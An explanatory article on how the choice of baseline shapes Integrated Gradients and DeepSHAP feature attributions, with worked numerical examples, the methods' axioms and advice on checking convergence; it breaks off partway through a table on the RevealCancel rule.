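# How the choice of baseline affects Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP

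## Why an attribution score needs a baseline

Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, its attribution, for its share in that output. Both need a second input, the baseline, which the analyst picks as the point of comparison. A different baseline can produce quite different attributions, even for the same network and input.

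Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a software tutorial, applies Integrated Gradients to a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The model labels "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" as negative. The baseline replaces every word with a padding token, the blank filler used to bring texts to equal length. The tutorial then highlights words with positive attributions in green and words with negative attributions in pink. "Dislike" has a positive score because it pushed the model towards the label "negative", and "love" has a negative score because it pushed the model away from that label.

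If the baseline is instead the same sentence with "like" in place of "dislike", we can predict most of the new picture without running the model. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline at each word to get that word's score, and here the difference is zero everywhere except at "dislike". "Love" therefore loses its colour, and "dislike" gets the whole score. Both pictures are correct, but the first divides up the difference between the model's outputs for the sentence and a row of blanks, while the second uses the version with "like" in place of the blanks. A coloured sentence like this (a saliency map) always shows shares of a difference between two outputs, so readers can't interpret it without knowing the output for the baseline.

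Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, measured a shift of this kind while explaining a model's uncertainty about its answer to an invented medical question. Eight tokens of the question gave a test result that separated two plausible diagnoses. With 128 other questions from the training data as baselines, those tokens received 2.07% of the total attribution (counting sizes and ignoring signs), a little less than an average stretch of the same length. With the same question minus the test result as the baseline, they received 52.59%. The second baseline gives zero to every token that the two versions share in the same position, which leaves few other tokens to receive attribution, so the higher share doesn't show that this baseline is better at finding clues. Fitting the shorter question to the length of the longer one also distorted the comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the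 model's uncertainty on the full question was 0.479 lower than on the original shorter question, but 0.003 higher than on the fitted version. This is a single example, and it is more a warning about baselines than a recommendation of either one.

### Features, embeddings and gradients

A feature is any part of the input that the analyst wants to score, such as a pixel in an image, the voltage at one moment of a heart recording, a word, or a DNA base. Networks compute with numbers, so words and bases need converting first.

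A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. In Seldon's example, each embedding has 768 numbers. Integrated Gradients produces an attribution for each number, and Seldon adds up the 768 attributions to get a single score per token. DNA is usually encoded more simply, with one-hot encoding, which represents each base with four numbers: A is (1, 0, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on for G and T. A sequence of 1,000 bases therefore enters the network as 4,000 numbers, most of them zeros.

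The network outputs a logit for each class it can choose or, in a language model, for each token that could come next. A logit is a score that can be any number, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. An analyst can compute attributions for either the logits or the probabilities.

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and all others stay fixed. If raising a feature by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Computing the gradients for all features takes only one backward pass through the network, and researchers used them for some of the earliest saliency maps. Gradients are a reasonable starting point because in a linear model the gradient is the feature's coefficient, and multiplying the coefficient by the feature's value is a common way to see what went into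 a prediction.

### Where the gradient fails

Deep networks are not linear, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, show the trouble with a network of one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU is a standard building block of neural networks. It returns its input when the input is positive and returns 0 otherwise. Working through a few values:

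| x | 1 − x | ReLU(1 − x) | f(x) | Gradient at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output rises steadily until x reaches 1, then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible because it is the only input. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so a score based on that gradient gives x no credit. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value doesn't fix this, because the product is zero at x = 2, where the gradient is zero, and also at x = 0, where the feature's value is zero. Christopher Potts ran this function in a teaching notebook and got a score of zero at both points, although the outputs differ.

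The flat stretch is an example of saturation, where the output has stopped responding to a feature that matters. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input example showing that the obvious alternative to gradients, removing features one at a time and watching the output, can miss such features too. The output rises with the sum of the inputs and levels off once the sum reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, if a DNA sequence has two copies of a pattern and the model needs only one, deleting one copy at a time would suggest that neither matters.

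Saturation also occurs in ordinary networks, not just in toy functions built to show it. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) took an image classifier with over 80% accuracy and faded its input from a baseline image to the real photograph. The output for the correct class rose sharply early on and then barely changed, so the gradient at the real photograph missed most of the change. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes near-zero gradients as expected in a well-fitted function. Converting logits to probabilities adds another flat region. In a two-class model, increasing the gap between the logits from 5 to 10 raises the probability of the favored class only from about 0.993 to 0.99995.

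The same problem arises with newer models. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for language models that reason in text, compares the score of a fixed response when the original words are in place with its score when some of them are masked. It does this because derivatives taken at the original text generally cannot recover how much masking changes the score.

### Compared with what?

A gradient answers a question about tiny changes near the input. "How much did this feature contribute?" is a question about a larger change, from some other state of affairs to this one, and it has no answer until someone names the other state. In the one-feature example, the input is 2 and the output is 1 throughout:

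| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Attribution to x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

All three attributions are correct. Compared with 1.5, having x at 2 really does make no difference.

People also explain things to each other by comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research that found everyday explanations take the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly say that blaming a cause means imagining the situation without it. To choose a baseline, Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

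Shrikumar and colleagues argue that using a method with no explicit baseline mostly hides the choice of baseline. Gradient times input behaves like a comparison with an all-zeros input, even if the analyst didn't intend one. The plain gradient does avoid a baseline, but only by describing the model's behaviour at a single point, which causes the problem described above.

A more promising idea is to pick a baseline that readers can ignore when they interpret the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one on which the output is close to zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself. But a near-zero output is not enough to make a baseline suitable. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline for an elephant photograph, the attributions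 could contain traces of the microscope. The researchers therefore also want a baseline with no signal, for example a black image for an object classifier.

"No signal" is hard to represent for many kinds of data. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model with blood sugar as one of its features. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so a zero baseline doesn't represent "no information". If a patient really had that reading, it would get an attribution of zero because the input equals the baseline, even though it would be the most alarming number on the chart.

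One option is to train the model on masked inputs, so that a mask can serve as the baseline. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens, so a mask has a learned meaning of "no information at this position". This avoids using a baseline unlike anything the model saw in training. However, only people who train the model can use this approach, and a blank is only one of the baselines a person might want to compare an input with.

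### Dividing the difference between two features

If a model has only one feature, that feature gets the whole difference, but with two features an attribution method has to divide the difference between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂ with the input (1, 1). For example, let x₁ be 1 when a review contains "not" and x₂ be 1 when it contains "good". The model's score for "complaint" is then 1 if the review contains both words and 0 otherwise.

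With the baseline (0, 0), where neither word is present, the score goes from 0 on the baseline to 1 on the input. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these outputs, which is 1. Giving each word 0.5 meets this requirement, but so does the silly division of 5 for "not" and −4 for "good". Completeness therefore fixes the total but not how it is divided between the words.

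The Shapley value is one principled way to divide the change in output among the features. To compute it, we switch the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and record how much the output changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over every possible order.

| Order | Change when "not" is added | Change when "good" is added |
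|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 | 1 |
| "good" first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The word added second gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each word half. Integrated Gradients also gives each word half. It moves both features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way.

If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, "not" is already present and only "good" changes. Both methods then give 0 to "not" and 1 to "good". The attributions still add up to 1, as completeness requires, so we can't use completeness to decide which baseline is right.

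The two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first number all the credit because it is always the smaller one along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from their baseline values to their input values. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems fair because the first number sets the output, but the output would be 0 if the second had stayed at 0.

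*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts a famous theorem supporting the Shapley value to show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The effects must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. The theorem applies only once someone has decided what a missing feature is, and it doesn't specify how to decide. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the version above, where a missing feature takes its value from the baseline.

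### Where the methods came from

DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all reached their standard form in 2017. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backward through a network instead of gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues had circulated a first version, *Not Just a Black Box*, in 2016. That same year, Lundberg and Lee connected DeepLIFT to Shapley values in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. Their 2017 paper named the general approach SHAP and introduced Deep SHAP, now usually written DeepSHAP, which uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to approximate Shapley values. Approximation is necessary because the number of possible feature orders grows very quickly, reaching 3,628,800 for ten features.

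The underlying mathematics comes from economics. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to split the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Later work applied the same idea to sharing costs, such as deciding how much each participant in a project should pay given how much each one demanded. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the averaging over orders to a cost-sharing method by Shapley and Martin Shubik. Integrated Gradients matches a different cost-sharing method, which Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974 for quantities that can grow smoothly.

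In those cost-sharing problems, the baseline is zero demand, meaning that the participant orders nothing. A pixel, an embedding or a blood test has no equally obvious way of being absent, so the researchers who borrowed the mathematics had to define one. Shrikumar and colleagues left users to choose a baseline from their knowledge of the subject. Lundberg and Lee started from the model's average output, as the best guess for someone who knows none of the feature values.

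## Computing Integrated Gradients and checking the sum

To run Integrated Gradients, an analyst chooses an output to explain, a baseline and a number of steps. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Choose one number from the model's output, such as the logit for the class "negative".
2. Choose a baseline, and record the output on the baseline and on the input.
3. Create a series of blends that move in equal steps from the baseline to the input.
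4. Compute the gradient of the output at each blend, and average the gradients for each feature.
5. Multiply each feature's average gradient by its value in the input minus its value in the baseline.
6. For text, add up the results over all the numbers in a token's embedding to get one score per token.
7. Check that the scores add up to the difference between the two recorded outputs.

### Logit or probability

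Sundararajan and colleagues explained a model's output probabilities, as do the examples in Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, the manual page for the method in the Alibi software library. Other researchers explain logits instead, which can change which features get credit.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show what can go wrong with logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But if that amount depends on a feature, the gradients of the logits do change. Take two small models that choose between classes A and B:

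| | Logit for A | Logit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | x₁ | 0 |
| Model 2 | x₁ + 5x₂ | 5x₂ |

These models give identical probabilities for every input. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the attributions for the logit of A are 1 and 0 in Model 1, but 1 and 5 in Model 2. The second feature looks more important in Model 2, although it never affects the model's prediction. The attributions for the probability of A are 0.23 and 0 in both models.

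Lerma and Lucas therefore favor probabilities for Integrated Gradients. The usual objection, that the gradient of a probability vanishes once the model is confident, matters less here because the method also collects gradients from earlier along the path. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of this family did better when explaining logits. A sensible compromise is to explain the difference between two logits. The 5x₂ then cancels, and the output doesn't flatten just because the model is confident. Lerma and Lucas also suggest the logarithm of the probability, which likewise cancels anything added to every logit.

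### The formula

Write F for the chosen output, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The attribution to feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α measures progress along a straight line. At α = 0 the blend is the baseline, at α = 0.5 it is halfway between the two, and at α = 1 it is the input. The integral is the average gradient over the whole line. A computer can't visit every point on the line, so it uses a Riemann sum over m evenly spaced points:

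IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

No token lies halfway between "good" and a blank, so for text the analyst blends embeddings instead of tokens. Here is the calculation for one token with an embedding of only three numbers:

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input minus baseline | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Product | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

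The token's score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2. Because the values are added with their signs, the token scores still add up to the difference in output. Some researchers then rescale the scores. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), for example, divides them by their overall size. Any rescaling should come after the sum check, because rescaled scores no longer add up to the difference.

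### A worked example

Take the saturated function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2. Integrated Gradients with five steps gives:

| Step | α | x | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 2/5, or 0.4. Multiplying by the input minus the baseline, which is 2, gives an attribution of 0.8. The correct value is 1, so the convergence delta (the gap between the computed sum and the difference in output) is 0.2 in size. More steps shrink it:

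| Steps | Attribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 21 | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| 101 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

With one step, the method uses only the gradient at the input and fails in the same way as a plain gradient. With more steps, the gap is 1 divided by the number of steps. The table uses odd numbers because an even number would put a point on the corner at x = 1, where the gradient has no single value. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also reports that doubling the steps roughly halved the gap for a variant of the method on synthetic data.

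Better placement of the points can reduce the number of steps needed. Alibi and another widely used library, Captum (*Integrated Gradients*), both default to 50 points and the Gauss-Legendre rule, which spaces the points unevenly and gives them different weights. With m points, the rule is exact whenever the gradient along the path is a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or lower. Ordinary networks get no such guarantee because they have corners like the one above. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed a network for graph data that uses only polynomial operations. If it has three of their nonlinear blocks, four points give the exact integral apart from rounding, but the analyst has to use their kind of network.

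### How many steps to use

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. They advised developers to check the sum and add steps if the gap was too large. For a translation model they used 100 to 1,000 steps, because the network was highly nonlinear.

More recent language models can need similar numbers of steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. Falcon, Llama and Mistral models improved little beyond about 500, while a Qwen model converged more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 steps for it. By contrast, *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth's weather and climate, recovered 99.42% of a change in predicted temperature with four steps in a Hurricane Laura example. The gap at four steps varied considerably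 between predictions, so the paper suggests eight steps for users with a suitable graphics processor.

An analyst may also need more points along the path for some baselines than for others. To explain the medical question described earlier, Achara and colleagues used 512 points for 123 of their 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting trial runs.

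An average gap can hide bad cases, so it helps to check the gap for every input. On a dataset with 6,941 features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports a median gap of about 0.003 for the ordinary method, but the largest gap was roughly 211,000 times the smallest. Percentages can also mislead when the outputs on the input and the baseline are almost equal, because 5% of their difference is then a tiny number. The absolute gap is more informative in that case. Captum returns the gap only if the user asks for it.

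### Why the sum can't validate the baseline

At each point on the path, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all features, of the feature's gradient times the difference between its input and baseline values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate along the path gives the total change in output, whatever the two endpoints are.

A correct sum is therefore evidence that the analyst used enough steps, but not that the baseline was sensible, because the baseline determines both the attributions and the difference they should add up to. The three baselines tried earlier on the one-feature example give different attributions, and all pass the check exactly. The doctored microscope picture would also pass the check if used as the baseline for an elephant photograph.

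Making the sum more accurate may do little to improve the explanation. Enguehard ran Integrated Gradients on a sentiment classifier with 50 steps and then with 250, which cut the average gap from 0.304 to 0.055. Masking the highest-scored fifth of the words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.345 with the 50-step scores and by 0.352 with the 250-step scores, so the extra steps barely changed how well the scores identified influential words.

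The total can also be nearly right when individual scores are not. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested three image classifiers on 2,500 photographs, dividing the path at the point where the logit had completed a set share of its total change. For Inception-v3, one of the classifiers, the logit completed 99% of its change in the first half of the path, on average. The second half contributed 1% of the sum, but its attributions were 1.6 times as large in absolute value as those from the first half, because large positive and negative scores cancelled each other. A calculation that skipped the second half would pass a 5% check while missing more than half of the total absolute attribution.

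Skipping the flat part of the path might even improve the scores. When Miglani and colleagues split the path at 90% of the change in output instead, the scores from the first part did better than those from the whole path on a test that removes pixels in order of their scores. This held for all three classifiers. Integrated Gradients compensates for the flat region at the input by including gradients from elsewhere on the path, but it still includes the flat region's noisy gradients. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the gradients along the path to see how much of it is flat.

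*GNN-VIEW* adds a check that compares the individual attributions from m steps with those from 2m. If they disagree, the analyst needs more steps even if the sum looks correct.

Sometimes extra steps won't close the gap. Completeness requires that the output not jump along the path, and mixture-of-experts language models can break this condition because they switch tokens between parts of the network. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, also point out that the path must not run along a crease in the function. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does this for max(x, y), so the gradients the formula needs don't exist anywhere on it.

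### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method with axioms, properties that they thought any good attribution method should have:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature that the model never uses gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. |
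| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline. |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores. |

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the saturated function shows. DeepLIFT can fail implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks that compute the same function in different ways:

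ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

With the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ for both networks, while DeepLIFT's attributions differ between the two networks.

Integrated Gradients is one of many path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. The choice of path can change the attributions. In the earlier example x₁ × x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature 1/2, while the curve x₂ = x₁² between the same points gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. Both results add up to 1, but the curve treats two interchangeable features differently. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Their theorem covers only methods that use a single path, so it doesn't rule out the Shapley value, which averages over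 many paths.

The theorem is false as worded. Lerma and Lucas (2021) note that symmetry restricts the path only when two features start at the same value and end at the same value. In all other cases a method can use a curve and still satisfy the axiom, and they constructed one that does. They call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the result by also requiring that a change of units, such as converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave a feature's attribution unchanged. Among single paths on which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line satisfies both this condition and symmetry.

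In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule that unused features get a score of zero. They based this on a cost-sharing theorem, which assumes that greater demand never lowers the total cost. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a network's output can fall as a feature rises, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. It does apply with one more axiom: if no feature lowers the output anywhere on the way from the baseline to the input, no feature gets a negative score. The methods that satisfy all of these axioms are averages over one or more paths.

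These corrections matter to anyone who cites the theorem as proof that Integrated Gradients is the one right method. They don't affect the choice of baseline, because both the original theorem and the repaired versions assume that someone has already chosen one. The condition about units holds only if the analyst converts the baseline along with the input, so it is easy to change the baseline by accident. An analyst who leaves the baseline at zero in both Fahrenheit and Celsius is using two different baselines, about 18 Celsius degrees apart.

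### The original advice on baselines

The axioms don't pick a baseline, so developers have to rely on practical advice, such as choosing one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues note that a black image and random noise both contain no object, but they thought the black image might show edges more cleanly. For text, they set every embedding to zero, except those of the start and end markers in the translation model. For molecules, they set the atom and atom-pair features to zero.

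Sundararajan et al. acknowledge that a zero embedding isn't a valid input to a text model. They defend it as a baseline because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a word's embedding would approach zero as the word became less important. Enguehard objects that the zero vector could happen to lie close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning. The argument from training makes zero a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't rule out such an overlap in any particular model.

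The two parts of the advice can also conflict. If a model assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes, each gets 0.001, which is close to zero. With two classes, each gets 0.5. If the two-class model's output on the input is 0.9, the attributions sum to 0.4, so readers can't treat them as shares of the whole prediction. Getting an output near zero would require a baseline with strong evidence for the other class, which would not represent an absence of signal.

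A black baseline can also cause the same problem as a blood sugar baseline of zero. Seldon gives the example of a model that decides whether a photograph shows day or night. Black pixels would get zero attribution, though they are probably among the best evidence for night.

Both Alibi and Captum use zeros if the user doesn't supply a baseline. The meaning of zeros depends on how the developer prepared the data. For example, if the developer subtracted the average color from each image, a baseline of zeros is a plain image in that average color instead of a black one.

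### The inputs along the path

The baseline also determines all the inputs between it and the real one:

| Baseline | What the model receives halfway along the path |
|---|---|
| Black image | The photograph at half brightness |
| Another photograph | A double exposure |
| Zero embeddings | Every word's embedding at half its length |
| Another sentence | A point between two words at each position |
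| Another DNA sequence | Positions that are half A and half G |

Some of these inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data. Training does little to make the model's outputs sensible on them, but Integrated Gradients still averages the model's gradients there. For instance, the logits can be erratic at points between DNA sequences. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) says that erratic gradients along the path cause the speckled noise common in image attributions.

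An invented function shows how much harm this can do:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 6x₁(1 − x₁)(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose each feature is 1 when a certain word is present and 0 when it is absent. The second term is then zero for every real input, so the output is simply x₁, and the second word never matters. Between 0 and 1, however, the second term comes alive. With the input (1, 1):

| Baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Sum | Difference in output |
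|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first baseline makes the irrelevant word look like strong evidence against the prediction. Replacing the 6 with 60 would change the scores to 11 and −10, and the sum would still be 1. The second baseline avoids the problem because x₂ stays at 1 throughout.

Sundararajan and colleagues worried that computing Shapley values may produce inputs unlike the training data, because it combines some features from the input with others from the baseline. Blends of the input and the baseline may also be unlike the training data.

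Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the distance from each blend on the path to the nearest real word's embedding. The average distance on a set of film-review sentences was 0.344 for the language model DistilBERT and 0.669 for RoBERTa. They then built a path that stays closer to real words, which cut these distances by about a third. The scores from this path also did better than ordinary Integrated Gradients on tests that remove or keep the top-scored words, in most combinations of three models and three datasets. But distance and performance were only weakly linked, with an average correlation of 0.32 on one of the tests.

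Enguehard worries about whole sentences as well as single words, because when every word moves at once, the blended sentence may have no clear meaning, or a different one from the original. Enguehard's method moves one word at a time from a mask token to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. It beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in most comparisons. However, because each word has its own baseline, the scores don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the original sentence and a fully masked one. Other researchers bend the path to avoid unstable regions, and *FRInGe* (2026) describes several such methods.

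Enguehard also repeated the comparison with Sanyal and Ren's method, this time with the mask token as the baseline instead of the padding token. Ordinary Integrated Gradients now performed better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, measured by how far the predicted class's probability fell after masking the top-scored words. Whether one path appears better than another can therefore depend on the baseline at which the path starts.

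## Computing DeepSHAP and checking the sum

DeepSHAP runs the network on the input and on a baseline, then works backward through the layers to divide up the difference between the two outputs. This calculation for a single baseline is DeepLIFT. With several baselines, DeepSHAP repeats it for each one and averages the scores. It doesn't need the blended inputs that Integrated Gradients uses.

### DeepLIFT step by step

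1. Run the network on the baseline and record the value of every neuron.
2. Run the network on the input and record the same values.
3. Subtract to get each neuron's difference from its baseline value.
4. For each operation in the network, compute a multiplier: the change in its output that comes from one of its inputs, divided by the change in that input.
5. Combine the multipliers from the output back to each feature, then multiply the result by the feature's value in the input minus its value in the baseline.

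The saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) makes a short example, again with the baseline 0 and the input 2:

| Quantity | On the baseline | On the input | Difference | Multiplier from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| 1 − x | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| f(x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The product of the three multipliers is −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1. DeepSHAP gets this exact answer in one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients with five steps gave 0.8.

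A feature usually affects the output through many neurons. If x reaches the output t through neurons y₁, y₂ and so on, the multipliers combine as follows:

m(x → t) = Σⱼ m(x → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → t)

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the chain rule for multipliers. It has the same form as the chain rule for gradients, so a library can use its ordinary backward pass and replace only the slopes at the nonlinear operations.

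Two rules supply most of the multipliers. Under the Linear rule, the multiplier for each input to a weighted sum is that input's weight. Under the Rescale rule, the multiplier for an operation with a single input, such as ReLU, is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. If the input hardly changes, the division would be unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead.

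Constants added inside the network get no credit, because they are the same for the input and the baseline. An example is ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0. When x rises from 9.99 to 10.01, the output rises from 0 to 0.01, and so does the score that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives x. With gradient times input, the score for x jumps from 0 to 10.01 and the score for the constant jumps from 0 to −10.

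Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining logits instead of probabilities. Suppose a logit is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. With the input (50, 0), the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets a score of about 0.5. With (100, 100), the probability is still almost 1, so x₁ and x₂ get only about 0.25 each, even though x₁ adds twice as much to the logit as it did with the first input. For models with several classes, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a feature's average score across all the classes from its score for each class. This removes anything that the feature adds equally to every logit.

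### Where Rescale matches Integrated Gradients

For one neuron applied to a weighted sum, Rescale and Integrated Gradients give identical scores. Write the neuron as y = g(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and write Δ for a value on the input minus the value on the baseline. Rescale gives feature i

wᵢ × Δxᵢ × Δy/Δz

Integrated Gradients gives it

Δxᵢ × wᵢ × (the average slope of g along the path)

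Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, z changes at a constant rate. The average slope of g is therefore its total change divided by the total change in z, or Δy/Δz, and the two expressions are equal. If z doesn't change, the slope is constant along the path and equals the gradient that DeepLIFT uses in that case.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proved that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinear slope replaced by an average slope of this kind. In a deeper network, Rescale multiplies the average slopes from different layers, while Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the path and then averages the products, so the two can give different results.

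The two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used to test implementation invariance show the difference, again with the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0):

| Network | Integrated Gradients | Rescale |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

In the second network, the input to the outer ReLU starts at 0, dips to −1/3 and ends at 1. The outer ReLU is off for the first half of the path, so that half contributes nothing to the Integrated Gradients attributions. Rescale uses only the endpoints. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1, the same as if the ReLU had been on for the whole path.

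All four pairs of scores add up to 1, so the sum check can't detect the disagreement. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training could produce either version of a network, depending on its random starting point. An analyst who retrains a model and gets new DeepLIFT scores therefore can't assume the model's behavior has changed.

The disagreement is often small in practice. Ancona and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on networks for handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. They set random groups of features to zero and compared the change in output with the sum of the group's scores. The two methods performed very similarly, except on an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies signals together.

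### Features that cancel each other out

Rescale and Integrated Gradients can agree with each other and still differ from the Shapley value. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as

min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3) again, the input to the ReLU, x₁ − x₂, goes from 0 to −2. The ReLU outputs 0 in both cases, so its multiplier is 0 and it adds nothing to either feature's attribution. The first feature gets an attribution of 1 from its direct connection to the output, and the second gets 0.

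Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule for nonlinear operations, RevealCancel, to deal with this. It separates the changes that push a neuron's input up from those that push it down, then computes a Shapley value for each group. Here x₁ pushes the ReLU's input up by 1 and x₂ pushes it down by 3:

| Order | Effect of the upward push on the ReLU | Effect of the downward push on the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
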